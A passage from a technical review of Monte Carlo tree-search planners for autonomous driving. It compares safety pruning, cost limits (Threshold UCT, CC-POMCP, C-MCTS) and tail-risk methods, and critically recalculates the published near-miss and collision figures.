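A value network can be badly wrong in unfamiliar traffic. The search therefore calculates upper and lower bounds without the network and moves any estimate outside them to the nearer bound. Without this correction, the planner was too optimistic, seldom slowed down and had more near misses throughout training. *HyPlan* (2025), from another group, describes a planner that uses a network's estimate as the upper bound during training. If that estimate is too low, the search may pass over a good action.

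Cai and Hsu count a near miss when the projected time to collision is below 0.33 seconds. The table compares the unguided search with three guided versions at Meskel Square and on two maps that the networks were not trained on, a Shanghai intersection and a Singapore highway. The rates per kilometre are again calculated from the other figures.

| Planner | Square: per 1,000 steps | Square: speed (m/s) | Square: per km | New maps: per 1,000 steps | New maps: speed (m/s) | New maps: per km |
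|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyP-DESPOT, no networks | 10.0 | 3.53 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 3.57 | 6.8 |
| Networks trained once | 8.5 | 3.16 | 8.1 | 5.7 | 3.09 | 5.5 |
| Closed loop, copying the planner | 5.7 | 2.74 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 2.74 | 5.4 |
| Closed loop, learning from rewards | 6.6 | 3.00 | 6.6 | 5.2 | 3.03 | 5.1 |

At the square, networks trained only once reduce near misses by 15 per cent per step but only 5 per cent per kilometre, so most of their apparent benefit comes from slower driving. The closed-loop version that copies the planner reduces them by 43 per cent per step and 27 per cent per kilometre, which is a real improvement, but it also drives 22 per cent slower. Collisions at lower speeds also do less harm, which neither rate measures.

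A network trained purely by trial and error, without search, drove very conservatively because frequent collision penalties kept it from learning the benefit of speeding up.

Cai and Hsu also increased the crowd at the square from 44 to 110 road users. The unguided search drove more slowly and had more near misses as the crowd grew. The guided search had fewer near misses than the unguided one, and its advantage grew with the crowd even though its trees were much smaller. This is good evidence that the networks partly make up for the growing number of possible futures.

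### Rare dangers and faster searches

Shortening the tree doesn't help when the sample of scenarios contains no dangerous behaviour. In *LEADER*, Danesh, Cai and Hsu (2022) trained a network to make dangerous intentions appear more often in the sample. Suppose the network raises the sampled chance of the motorcyclist cutting across from 1 per cent to 20 per cent, so that it happens in about 13 of 64 scenarios. The search gives each of these scenarios a weight of 0.01/0.20, or 0.05, so together they still count for about 1 per cent. The search therefore almost always examines the danger without overestimating how likely it is.

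In 400 runs with new routes and traffic, LEADER had half the collision rate of a DESPOT planner that samples all intentions equally. It also travelled further, averaging 115 metres against 102, and drove faster at the end of training, so it did not avoid collisions by moving less. The absolute rates are doubtful. Danesh and colleagues report 0.007 collisions per 1,000 steps, but 400 such runs at 3 metres per second would take about 46,000 steps, which implies only a third of one collision in total. The figure is more plausible as a rate per step.

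Later planners rely on forecasts from neural networks or on simpler actions. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), an early version of *Hi-Drive*, made the search manageable by letting the car choose among whole driver models. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sped up *Hi-Drive*'s search by processing many scenarios in parallel on an ordinary processor. It uses QMDP, which treats everything as known after the first action, so the computer can search a separate tree for each of its 64 scenarios.

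The planner takes 14 milliseconds to produce a plan, compared with 259 for HyP-DESPOT and 503 for *Hi-Drive*. It simulates 227 times as many branches per millisecond as *Hi-Drive* in sparse traffic and 1,073 times as many in dense traffic.

The effect on safety is much smaller. Jin and colleagues tested the planner on nuPlan, a benchmark of city driving, among vehicles that replay recorded movements. On 1,118 regular scenes, it scored 99.36 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, against 98.74 for HyP-DESPOT. Those scores are equivalent to failing about 7 and 14 scenes respectively. On 272 harder scenes, the equivalent figures were about 9 and 10. Driving scores stopped improving after roughly 14 milliseconds of computing, even when the planner had 100, which suggests that forecasts or the short list of nine manoeuvres limit it more than computing time does.

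### The freezing robot problem

Even a very fast search fails if every path looks unsafe. In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rejects all forward paths, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Uncertain forecasts are one reason a planner can get stuck. Suppose a pedestrian stands in the middle of an 8-metre road and could walk in any direction at 1.4 metres per second. After two seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 2.8 metres of the starting point, which leaves 1.2 metres on either side. That is too narrow for a car, so a planner that has to avoid every possible position can't pass.

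*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an argument that a robot that doesn't expect people to adapt to it can freeze even if it forecasts everyone's path perfectly. For example, if people cross in front of such a car every two seconds and it needs three seconds to get through, it will wait until the stream ends. In a real crowd, somebody would probably slow down and let it pass.

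The reward can also make a car freeze. In the version of Context-POMDP that Luo and colleagues describe, the penalty is 3,000 × (v² + 0.5) for a collision at speed v and 1 per step for standing still. A crash at 6 metres per second therefore carries the same penalty as standing still for ten hours. A discount factor of 0.99 limits the total penalty for standing still forever to 100, so the planner would choose that over a plan that soon leads to a full-speed crash in just one of 500 scenarios. Cai and Hsu's later reward penalises waiting more heavily, so that the same crash is equivalent to 51 minutes of standing still, before discounting.

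Trautman, Ma and colleagues argue in *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates human cooperation. Context-POMDP does this by using GAMMA to predict how road users who are paying attention will make room, which probably helped it keep moving at 4.5 metres per second.

The danger is that the other person may not cooperate. Suppose two vehicles must change their relative velocity by 2 metres per second to avoid a collision, and the planner expects each to contribute half. If the other driver is looking at a phone and doesn't react, only half the necessary change happens. Even if 95 per cent of drivers make room, a car that relies on them 20 times in a trip has a 64 per cent chance of meeting at least one who doesn't, and it then needs enough space to stop. Trautman (2017) warns in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that modelling humans and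 robots independently can also make a planner too aggressive, so ignoring cooperation isn't reliably safe either.

SUMMIT is a poor test of this danger because GAMMA both moves the crowd and predicts its movements for the planner. The simulated road users therefore share responsibility for avoiding collisions much as predicted. Context-POMDP allows for distracted road users, but real people may also misread the car's intention, or notice the car and refuse to yield.

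*Frozone* (2020) describes a way to avoid some freezing without assuming that pedestrians will cooperate. The robot predicts where pedestrians might block it and steers around that area. The method is for crowds of up to one person per square metre, and the paper acknowledges that beyond a certain density, freezing is hard to avoid entirely unless pedestrians cooperate.

A car can also test for cooperation by edging forward and stopping if nobody yields. DESPOT can plan this, because its tree branches on what the car will observe. Vec-QMDP is less suited to it because, in its search, other road users follow their sampled paths whatever the car does, and the car gains nothing by finding out more about them. Cai and Hsu suggest letting humans control some or all of the simulated road users to learn how people would respond to such driving.

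## A roundabout where unsafe branches are cut from the tree

The planners for crowded streets penalize crashes. *Safety-Critical Multi-Agent MCTS for Mixed Traffic Coordination at Unsignalized Roundabout* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter search, which removes any branch whose estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold, no matter how much time the branch would save.

The simulated roundabout has two lanes and no traffic lights. In one test, four automated cars approach from different directions at the same time, and in the other, four human-driven cars join them. At every step, each automated car has 75 possible actions, which combine five accelerations, five steering rates and three lane decisions, so the four cars have about 32 million joint actions. The search predicts human drivers with the Intelligent Driver Model and adds a random error that grows with time. The error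 is larger near exits and in the outer lane, where drivers have more room to move sideways.

### Separate checks for cars, people and kerbs

When the search reaches a new node, it checks the automated car against every other vehicle and against the edges of the road. The first part of the risk score measures how close two vehicles are at that moment:

r = e^(−d/dₛ) · (1 + λ|Δv|/v_max).

Here d is the distance between them, dₛ the safe distance, Δv their difference in speed and λ a constant. The safe distance grows when the vehicles differ in speed, heading or lane. A second part, R, looks ahead over T steps and counts only distances shorter than dₛ:

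R = (1/T) Σ ρₜ/(1 + t), with ρₜ = (1 − dₜ/dₛ)² if dₜ < dₛ, and 0 otherwise.

Near misses in the next step therefore count for more than later ones. For two automated cars, the risk is a weighted sum of r and R. For a human-driven car, the planner adds a third term, the probability that the car will come within the safe distance.

The planner removes a node if the risk exceeds 0.8 with another automated car or 0.6 with a human driver, or if the car comes too close to the road's edge. These thresholds are not probabilities of crashing. Suppose all the weight is on r, the safe distance is 3 metres and both vehicles travel at the same speed. A threshold of 0.8 then lets them come as close as 0.67 metres, and a threshold of 0.6 as close as 1.53 metres. Lin and colleagues don't give the weights, so readers can't calculate the distances their planner keeps.

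The search stops at a removed node, without a rollout or further branches, which saves a lot of computing. In *Safety-Critical Decision Making and Coordination for Autonomous Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, a doctoral thesis on a closely related planner for intersections, Lin (2026) reports that pruning leaves four or five of the 15 actions at each node. Four levels of that tree contain around 400 action sequences instead of 50,625.

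Pruning may also hide how risky an action is. If removed nodes add nothing to the averages above them, an action that leaves 70 of the 75 next moves unsafe can score as well as one that leaves all 75 safe. But the risk scores also enter the reward, so the search can partly account for risk before it reaches a threshold.

### Collisions, arrivals and cars that did neither

Lin and colleagues compare their planner with two methods from game theory. In the Stackelberg method, one car commits to a plan and the others respond. In the Nash method, every car's plan is the best reply to all the others. They also compare it with their own search without the adaptive risk checks. The "neither" columns below are 100 per cent minus the arrival and collision rates.

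| Planner | Automated: arrived | Automated: collided | Automated: neither | Mixed: arrived | Mixed: collided | Mixed: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg | 75.6% | 16.8% | 7.6% | 54.8% | 33.0% | 12.2% |
| Nash | 82.3% | 11.4% | 6.3% | 60.2% | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| Search without adaptive checks | 84.1% | 13.7% | 2.2% | 68.4% | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| Pruned search, 3 levels | 90.2% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 86.1% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
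| Pruned search, 8 levels | 94.4% | 0.2% | 5.4% | 92.9% | 1.5% | 5.6% |

The pruned search with eight levels had by far the fewest collisions, but over 5 per cent of its cars neither crashed nor arrived. In fully automated traffic, that was 27 times the share that crashed. These cars may still have been waiting when the run ended. The search without adaptive checks had fewer such cars in fully automated traffic, though the difference is small compared with the spread of the results. In mixed traffic it had nearly three times as many, so the table doesn't show that pruning generally makes cars hesitate.

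The extra levels probably help because a car needs time to stop. If each level lasts 0.2 seconds, as in the intersection planner, three levels cover 0.6 seconds and eight cover 1.6 seconds. A car travelling at 5 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared takes one second to stop, so the three-level search can't check a complete stop.

Near misses follow the same pattern as collisions. In mixed traffic, the eight-level search had a post-encroachment time below 1.0 second in 3.1 per cent of cases, compared with 13.3 per cent without adaptive checks, 15.2 per cent for Nash and 28.0 per cent for Stackelberg. For fully automated traffic, Lin and colleagues give 1.0 per cent in their summary but report no such cases in their results. They don't state how many runs they made, so readers can't tell how far chance could explain either figure.

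The safety gain did not come from driving slowly. In mixed traffic, the eight-level search averaged 5.23 metres per second, compared with 4.83 for the version without adaptive checks. In automated traffic, it was slightly slower, at 5.31 compared with 5.44.

Lin found a clearer slowdown at an intersection shared by four automated and four human-driven cars. The pruned planner took 11.9 seconds on average, against 10.0 for ordinary MCTS. It had a collision in one of 40 trials (2.5 per cent), while ordinary MCTS had collisions in seven. If the two were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 per cent of the time. One collision in 40 trials is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to 13 per cent.

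### What pruning can guarantee

The safety check prevents the planner from selecting any trajectory on which it predicts a collision. This is a narrower guarantee than Lin's claim that the check ensures "that no collision trajectory can be selected". The basic version of the intersection planner predicts that other cars will hold their speed and direction, which Lin acknowledges may be too optimistic when they accelerate or turn. In the experiments, some collisions still occurred after unsafe branches were removed.

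Later tests by the Glasgow group that developed the roundabout planner found that collisions depended heavily on how the search predicted human drivers. When it used the Intelligent Driver Model with no random error, there were no collisions. The simulated drivers follow the same model, so the predictions were correct. When the search assumed larger errors for the outer lane than for the inner one, the collision rate was 2 per cent. When it assumed the same error in both lanes, the rate was 11 per cent, because the wider safety margin made the cars so cautious that they hesitated and blocked one another. Since the simulated drivers matched the error-free predictions, the tests can't show whether lane-specific errors would help among real drivers.

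The required distance matters just as much. Raising the minimum from 1 metre to 2 metres cut the collision rate from 9 per cent to 2 per cent. Raising it to 3 metres cut the rate only to 1 per cent, while the cars' average deviation from their intended paths almost doubled, from 0.73 to 1.42 metres.

Even with accurate forecasts and a well-chosen distance, a threshold at each node does not limit the risk of the whole plan. If each of eight steps carries an independent 5 per cent chance of a crash, every step may pass the threshold, but the plan has a 34 per cent chance of a crash. Threshold UCT addresses this by limiting accumulated expected cost.

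### When every moving branch fails

Suppose an automated car is waiting to enter the roundabout while a human driver already on it approaches at 5 metres per second. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the weight is on r again. The safe distance is 3 metres, λ is 0.5 and the maximum speed is 10 metres per second. The closest distances in the table are invented.

| Action | Closest distance (m) | Speed difference (m/s) | Risk | Passes at 0.6? | Passes at 0.4? |
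|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5.0 | 5 | 0.24 | Yes | Yes |
| Creep forward | 3.0 | 4 | 0.44 | Yes | No |
| Enter slowly | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 | No | No |
| Enter briskly | 2.4 | 1 | 0.47 | Yes | No |

At a threshold of 0.6, the search removes the slow entry but can still choose to creep or enter briskly. At 0.4, it can only wait. If similar cars keep coming, the planner will choose to wait every time and the car will stop moving, as robots do in dense crowds. At 0.2, the search removes waiting too, leaving the planner with no actions to choose from.

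At the normal risk threshold of 0.6, the search can cut every branch for a car already in the roundabout. Suppose a human driver cuts in and leaves a gap of 1 metre, with both cars at the same speed. Holding that speed gives a risk of 0.72. Braking at 5 metres per second squared for 0.2 seconds widens the gap to 1.1 metres but raises the risk to 0.73, because the formula counts a difference in speed as risk even when the cars are moving apart. Both actions exceed the threshold, so the search removes braking even though the car needs to brake.

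Lin and colleagues describe no fallback for this case. The basic search in Lin's thesis returns the first action with the highest average result, so it has no action to return if the safety check has removed them all. A designer could make the car brake as hard as it can, but the car behind might run into it. The car could instead take the action with the lowest risk, but then the threshold would no longer be a firm limit.

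### Overriding another driver

In *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2020) use MCTS to decide when to override an ordinary driving program that controls a car on a three-lane highway. The search always has an action to return because its candidates include the program's own choice, along with emergency braking and lane changes.

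The safeguard takes over if

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_program) > 1,

where a is the best alternative. The reward is 5 points for each 0.75-second step without a collision and nothing after a crash. The search looks 12 steps ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, so nine seconds without a crash are worth 46 points. To justify an override, the alternative must therefore reduce the chance of an immediate crash by more than about 2 percentage points, or the chance of a crash halfway through by about 5. If all the options are equally dangerous, the program keeps control. If a crash is unavoidable, the search prefers the action that delays it longest.

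Rollouts follow the driving program, so the search first estimates how well the program would perform by itself. Cao and colleagues limit interventions further by allowing the safeguard to act only when the gap ahead is shorter than a conservative following distance.

They compared it with two safeguards designed for the worst case. One, based on a rule called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), brakes hard whenever the gap is too short to stop behind a car that brakes fully. The other, called reachable set, can also change lanes and assumes that surrounding cars may make the most dangerous moves they can. The driving programs were the Gipps model, which follows the car ahead without changing lanes, and a "human-like" combination of IDM and MOBIL. Each row of the table covers 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds each, totalling about 7,200 to 7,400 kilometres, among deliberately aggressive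 drivers.

| Driving program | Safeguard | Collisions | Interventions per 1,000 km | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps, emergency braking only | RSS | 61 | 92.6 | 56.2 |
| Gipps, emergency braking only | MCTS | 54 | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Gipps, braking and lane changes | Reachable set | 66 | 96.3 | 56.2 |
| Gipps, braking and lane changes | MCTS | 43 | 51.0 | 59.3 |
| Human-like | Reachable set | 106 | 167.7 | 57.5 |
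| Human-like | MCTS | 78 | 80.5 | 60.6 |

MCTS intervened less in every comparison and let the car travel about 5 per cent faster. The evidence on collisions is weaker. If the systems were equally safe, a difference as large as that between 54 and 61 would be common, and differences as large as the other two would each occur only 4 or 5 per cent of the time. Much of the advantage comes from steering. With the Gipps program and lane changes allowed, MCTS braked hard 28 times and started about 340 lane changes, while the reachable-set safeguard braked hard 687 times and started 6 lane changes.

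The intervention rate somewhat understates how often the MCTS safeguard intervenes. It counts only lane changes started by a safeguard and braking at 2.3 metres per second squared or more. This captures every RSS intervention, since the RSS safeguard always brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but it misses the times when the MCTS safeguard coasts or brakes lightly.

Cao and colleagues also reweighted the crashes to estimate what would happen in ordinary traffic. With the human-like program, they estimate 1.4 collisions per million kilometres for MCTS and 2.2 for the reachable-set safeguard. The human-like program had the most collisions in aggressive traffic but the lowest estimated rates in ordinary traffic, which they attribute to its choice of emptier lanes. They give no margins of error, and a few heavily weighted crashes can dominate such an estimate.

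All 90,000 runs used a safeguard, so the experiment doesn't show how many crashes any safeguard prevented. Repeating the runs from the same starting traffic with the safeguard switched off would show how often the driving program crashes on its own and how often the safeguard intervened unnecessarily.

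## Searching under a cost limit: Threshold UCT on a model of Manhattan

The roundabout planner checks risk one step at a time, so a plan can pass every check and still be dangerous as a whole. In *Threshold UCT*, Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues (2024) instead limit the total cost that a planner expects to incur over an entire task. They tested the search on a model of Manhattan's streets in which the cost comes from late jobs, not collisions. The same search could limit collisions, but the way it uses up the permitted cost would create problems in a car.

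### A limit instead of a penalty

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function c(s, a, s′) to the usual states, actions, transition rule and rewards. The planner has to

maximize E[ Σ γ_rⁱ rᵢ ] while keeping E[ Σ γ_cⁱ cᵢ ] ≤ Δ.

The sums run over the T steps of the task. Here rᵢ and cᵢ are the reward and cost at step i, γ_r and γ_c are their discount factors, and Δ is the highest expected cost allowed. If a collision costs 1 and ends the task, and γ_c is 1, the expected cost is the probability of a collision. Setting Δ to 0.01 then allows an average of one collision per 100 tasks.

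With a fixed collision penalty, the car accepts more risk when it has more to gain. Suppose the penalty is 100 points. On a quiet street, pulling out gains 2 points and carries a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash. The expected penalty is 0.5 points, so the car goes. In dense traffic, where the alternative is a long wait, pulling out gains 10 points and carries a 5 per cent chance of a crash. The expected penalty is 5 points, so the car goes again, at ten times the risk. If the crash risk were instead limited to 1 per cent, the car would pull out only on the quiet street. A penalty between 200 and 400 points would have the same effect in these two situations, but the designer would have to know that range in advance, and other traffic would require different penalties.

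A limit has its own weakness, which is that the planner has no reason to reduce a risk already below it. Under a limit of 1 per cent, the car would accept a 0.9 per cent chance of a crash to save a tenth of a second. Adding a collision penalty to the reward while keeping the limit would discourage this. Constrained problems are also often harder to solve than problems with a single combined reward, as *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (2022) notes.

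### One multiplier for the whole search

The simplest way to enforce a limit is to block every action whose estimated cost exceeds it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*, point out that this can make the planner too conservative, since a few unlucky simulations may rule out an action that is actually within the limit. Their algorithm, CC-POMCP, looks for the right penalty during the search. It uses a standard technique, the Lagrangian method, which replaces the constrained problem with

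min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ Payoff(π) + λ (Δ − Cost(π)) ].

Here π is a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, and the multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. The search keeps separate averages for reward and cost, Q_R and Q_C, and uses Q_R − λQ_C in the UCT formula. After each iteration it adds α(Q_C − Δ) to λ, where α is a step size, so the penalty rises when the estimated cost is above the limit Δ and falls when it is below.

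Suppose a car can merge carefully, with a payoff of 1.0 and an expected cost of 0.01, or boldly, with a payoff of 1.5 and an expected cost of 0.03. The cost limit is 0.02. Bold merging scores higher whenever λ is below 25. If α is 10, each iteration that favours the bold merge raises λ by 0.1, so a search that starts with λ at 0 favours bold merging for its first 250 iterations, while one that starts at 50 favours careful merging for as long. In both searches, λ then moves back and forth around 25, because neither merge has an expected cost of exactly 0.02.

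Lee and colleagues shrink the steps over time, which damps the swings but also slows the correction of a bad starting value. Kurečka and colleagues point out that the search meanwhile gathers its data from driving that is either too cautious or too risky. This matters most when the planner has time for only a few hundred iterations. The convergence theorem for CC-POMCP also assumes that the search discards its tree after each change to λ. If the search keeps the tree, the averages mix results collected under different penalties.

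At λ = 25 the two merges score the same, and the best policy within the limit is to choose between them at random. Lee and colleagues calculate the probabilities that bring the expected cost exactly to the limit.

### A curve at every node

Threshold UCT stores a Pareto curve at each node instead of using a multiplier. The curve lists the best available combinations of expected cost and expected payoff from that point on. Threshold UCT uses these curves to choose where to search next, whereas the freeway study used such curves to compare finished planners.

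Backup calculates an action's curve from the curves of the states it may lead to, weighting each state by its probability. Suppose a car signals to merge. There is a 90 per cent chance that the neighbouring driver makes room, in which case the car merges at no cost for a payoff of 10. If the driver doesn't make room, the car can give up, for a payoff of 4, or force its way in, for a payoff of 9 and a cost of 0.2.

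| Plan after signalling | Expected cost | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Give up if there is no room | 0 | 9.4 |
| Force a way in if there is no room | 0.02 | 9.9 |

Both points go on the curve for signalling. The node then merges the curves of all its actions and drops every point that another point, or a random mix of other points, beats. In the freeway example, this would remove the middling way of driving.

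A new node starts with two points, one for the cost and payoff of its rollout and one with zero cost and zero payoff. The second point keeps the search from abandoning a branch only because a crude rollout went badly. It also builds in the assumption that there is a harmless way out until the search shows otherwise. That assumption is wrong for a car one second from an unavoidable crash, and the search corrects it only when the tree extends as far as the crash.

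During the search, each action gets an exploration bonus of

C · α(h) · √( ln N(h) / (N(h,a) + 1) ),

where h is the history of states and actions leading to the node, and α(h) is the spread between the highest and lowest values there. The search adds the bonus to the payoff of every point on the action's curve and subtracts it from the cost, so a rarely tried action looks both more rewarding and safer than its results so far suggest. When the planner picks the action it will actually carry out, it leaves the bonus out.

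### Choosing the riskier action by lot

To choose an action, the planner finds the two points on the combined curve whose costs lie closest to the limit, one below and one above. It picks the riskier one with probability

(Δ − c_low) / (c_high − c_low).

The probability of choosing the bold merge over the careful one is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.5, so the planner chooses each half the time. The expected cost is 0.02, equal to the limit, and the expected payoff is 1.25. With a limit of 0.015, the planner would merge boldly a quarter of the time.

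If every point on the curve is within the limit, the planner takes the action with the highest payoff. If every point exceeds it, the planner takes the action with the lowest cost. It therefore always has an action to return, even after a sudden cut-in. The roundabout planner's pruning does not ensure this.

Random choice is mathematically sound but awkward for a car. If the costs are crash probabilities, 10,000 merges will lead to about 200 crashes, 150 of them after bold merges. The average risk is within the limit, but passengers in cars that merge boldly face a 3 per cent risk that nothing about their situation justifies. Other drivers would also find the car harder to predict, and an engineer investigating a crash would need a record of the random draw to reproduce the decision. A designer could forbid random choice and make the car always merge carefully, but in this example that gives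 up a fifth of the payoff.

Frequent replanning makes random choice worse. A car that plans ten times a second and starts each time with a fresh limit of 0.02 has a 99.9 per cent chance of drawing the bold merge at least once within a second. The planner therefore has to store its earlier draws.

### Carrying the limit forward

After every action, Threshold UCT sets a new limit for the rest of the task. This limit starts from 0.01 if it drew the careful merge and from 0.03 if it drew the bold one. Threshold UCT then adjusts the limit for what happened next.

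In the signalling example, a planner with a limit of 0.02 intends to force its way in if the neighbour leaves no room, which happens one time in ten. If the neighbour makes room, the new limit is 0. If not, it is 0.2, because the planner had reserved its whole allowance for that case. The car may then accept a one-in-five chance of a crash when traffic is least cooperative. The original limit permits this because 10 per cent of 0.2 is 0.02. An engineer who finds it unacceptable would need a second limit on the risk at each step, like the one at the roundabout.

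The adjustment is still necessary, as Kurečka and colleagues show with a small example in which CC-POMCP exceeds its cost limit. The limit is 0.5, and the first action leads with equal probability to two states. In one, a cost of 1 is unavoidable, which already brings the expected cost to 0.5, so the agent should accept no cost in the other. CC-POMCP leaves the limit at 0.5 in both states, so its total expected cost is 0.75.

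When the limit is higher than the cost the planner expects, the planner spreads the surplus over the possible outcomes in case its cost estimates are too low. When even the lowest-cost plan exceeds the limit, the planner assigns the shortfall to the outcome that occurred.

Kurečka and colleagues prove that if some policy meets the limit, Threshold UCT can get arbitrarily close to meeting it, given enough iterations per decision. The proof assumes that the search's simulator draws outcomes with their true probabilities. If a merge crashes 1 per cent of the time in the simulator but 3 per cent of the time on the road, the car will exceed its limit threefold even if the algorithm works perfectly. The theorem also covers a task with a fixed number of steps, whereas a car drives for years, so somebody has to decide whether the limit applies to a junction, a trip or a day.

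### Jobs in midtown Manhattan

The Manhattan model has 250 junctions and eight maintenance points. The vehicle always reaches the junction it chooses, but the time each street takes is random, with a distribution based on Uber's travel data for New York. Jobs come up at the maintenance points at regular intervals. When the vehicle is within 200 or 400 metres of one of these points, depending on the test, it can accept or decline the job. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the point and incurs a cost of 0.1 if it arrives late.

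The planner in the Manhattan model chooses only routes and jobs, although Kurečka and colleagues describe the model as an autonomous vehicle navigating the city's streets. The model has no lanes, pedestrians or individual cars to avoid, and it represents traffic only as delay. A limit of 0.3 allows an average of three late jobs per 200-step run.

The tests covered 600 configurations, with cost limits from 0 to 0.6 and various deadlines and request intervals. Each planner ran 300 times on every configuration. Besides CC-POMCP, Kurečka and colleagues tested RAMCP, which ignores cost while it builds the tree and then solves a linear program to find a plan within the cost limit. The table gives results for the longest of three time limits per decision. The percentages are shares of configurations, each judged by its average cost over the 300 runs.

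| Planner | Simulations per decision | Average cost within the limit | Expected cost clearly below limit + 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold UCT | 387 | 75% | 100% |
| CC-POMCP | 349 | 94% | 100% |
| RAMCP | 427 | 25% | 45% |

CC-POMCP looks safest, but it declined almost every job. Threshold UCT earned up to ten times as much. RAMCP earned well when it stayed within the limit, but its cost estimates were often too low. Its remaining allowance then grew until it had practically no limit.

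Threshold UCT exceeded the limit in a quarter of the configurations, but this is less serious than it sounds because it tries to use its whole allowance. A planner whose true expected cost equals the limit would average slightly more than the limit in about half of all configurations by chance. The last column uses a statistical test to allow for chance, but it also adds a margin of 0.05, or half a late job per run. If a crash had a cost of 1, the same margin would allow one extra crash in every 20 trips.

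Another task, in which a robot collects gold in a maze, is closer to a collision problem because stepping on a trap may destroy the robot, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run. By the looser standard, Threshold UCT met the limit in 87 per cent of configurations with small mazes and 94 per cent with large ones, compared with 64 and 94 per cent for CC-POMCP. So even with the margin, Threshold UCT did not reliably stay within the limit when the harm was a single catastrophic event.

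The curves also take time to compute. In the small mazes, Threshold UCT ran 324 simulations per decision in the time CC-POMCP ran 954. The difference disappears in Manhattan because the slow simulator there takes up most of the time.

A few hundred simulations are enough to estimate how often jobs run late, but crashes are too rare to estimate this way. If the limit is one crash in a thousand, a merge with twice that risk still has about a 45 per cent chance of producing no crashes in 400 simulations, while a single crash would put the estimate for even a very safe merge over the limit. With so few simulations, a car could not tell which of its options meet the limit.

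### Learning the cost in advance

*C-MCTS* (Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues, 2023) addresses this shortage by training a safety critic, a set of neural networks that predict cost, before the car sets off. The training uses a detailed simulator that would be too slow to use while driving. During planning, the search builds its tree with a faster, cruder simulator and cuts a branch if the cost so far plus the critic's average prediction exceeds the limit.

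This rule is stricter than a limit on the average cost over outcomes. In the signalling example, the branch where the car forces its way in has a cost of 0.2, so a search with a limit of 0.02 would cut it, no matter how rarely the neighbour refuses to make room.

The critic also saves search time. In a task where a rover collects rocks with a limited number of sensor readings, C-MCTS scored 11.0 with about 1,000 iterations, while the version of CC-POMCP that Parthasarathy and colleagues tested scored 9.8 with about a million. In another task, wind pushed the agent towards unsafe squares 30 per cent of the time. The planning simulator had no wind, and in the training simulator the wind blew 25 per cent of the time. C-MCTS avoided the windy route and never entered an unsafe square. CC-POMCP, which relied on the planning simulator, sometimes took that route and broke the limit.

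Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that repeated training eventually produces a critic that keeps the planner within the limit. Their argument applies to the detailed simulator, so it depends on that simulator closely matching the real world. When the simulator modeled the rover's sensor as much better than it was, the rover broke its limit more often.

The critic's treatment of unfamiliar situations is a more serious problem for driving. If its networks' predictions differ too much, the search ignores them and keeps the branch. In one test, a strict standard for agreement led the search to ignore most predictions, and the agent exceeded its limit. A car would lose this safety check in unusual traffic, where the predictions are most likely to differ.

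### Limiting the chance of failure

Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, limit the probability that any failure occurs during the task. A neural network estimates the probability of failure after the next step, p′, and the search combines it with the probability p of failing now:

p + δ(1 − p)p′.

When δ is 1, the estimate includes the risk that builds up over many steps, which the roundabout planner leaves out. A smaller δ gives less weight to later failures, so a long plan looks safer than it is.

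The search also adjusts its own limit. When an action's estimated risk is above the current limit, the limit rises by η(1 − Δ₀), and otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀, where Δ₀ is the target and η a step size. For a target of 1 per cent, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The limit used to choose actions never falls below the target, and at least one action is always available. The car can therefore keep moving when every option is dangerous, but the target is no longer a firm limit, and Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the adjustment may lead to deviations from it.

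In the aircraft collision test, the planner had no failures in 100 runs with a target failure rate of 1 per cent. By the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be 3 per cent. In a navigation task with the same target, it failed in 1 per cent of runs, against 66 per cent for a version trained with a fixed limit. It also did better than a similar planner with a failure penalty, at every penalty tested. These results depend on the accuracy of the network's risk estimates and of the simulator used to train it. None of the tests involved road traffic.

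### Limiting the worst cases

An expected cost can hide rare disasters. The average is 0.02 if every trip has a cost of 0.02, but also if 98 trips in 100 have a cost of 0 and two have a cost of 1. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) distinguishes these cases by averaging only the worst outcomes. Over the worst tenth of trips, it is 0.02 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, put a limit on CVaR and adjust a multiplier during the search, much as CC-POMCP does. Their first guarantee holds once the search has visited each node at least

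N = (4 / (1 − α)²) · ln(2K/δ) / ε²

times. Here 1 − α is the share of worst outcomes, K the number of separate limits, δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and ε the permitted error. For the worst tenth, one limit, a 5 per cent chance of failure and an error of 0.1, this comes to about 148,000 visits per node. A driving planner that runs a few hundred iterations per decision gets nowhere near that.

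The proof also assumes that simulated costs are independent samples, although a tree search changes what it samples as it learns. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers consider Kocsis and Szepesvári's original analysis of UCT incorrect because of a similar assumption. The proof for Threshold UCT depends less on that assumption, because it requires only that the search keeps returning to every possible history.

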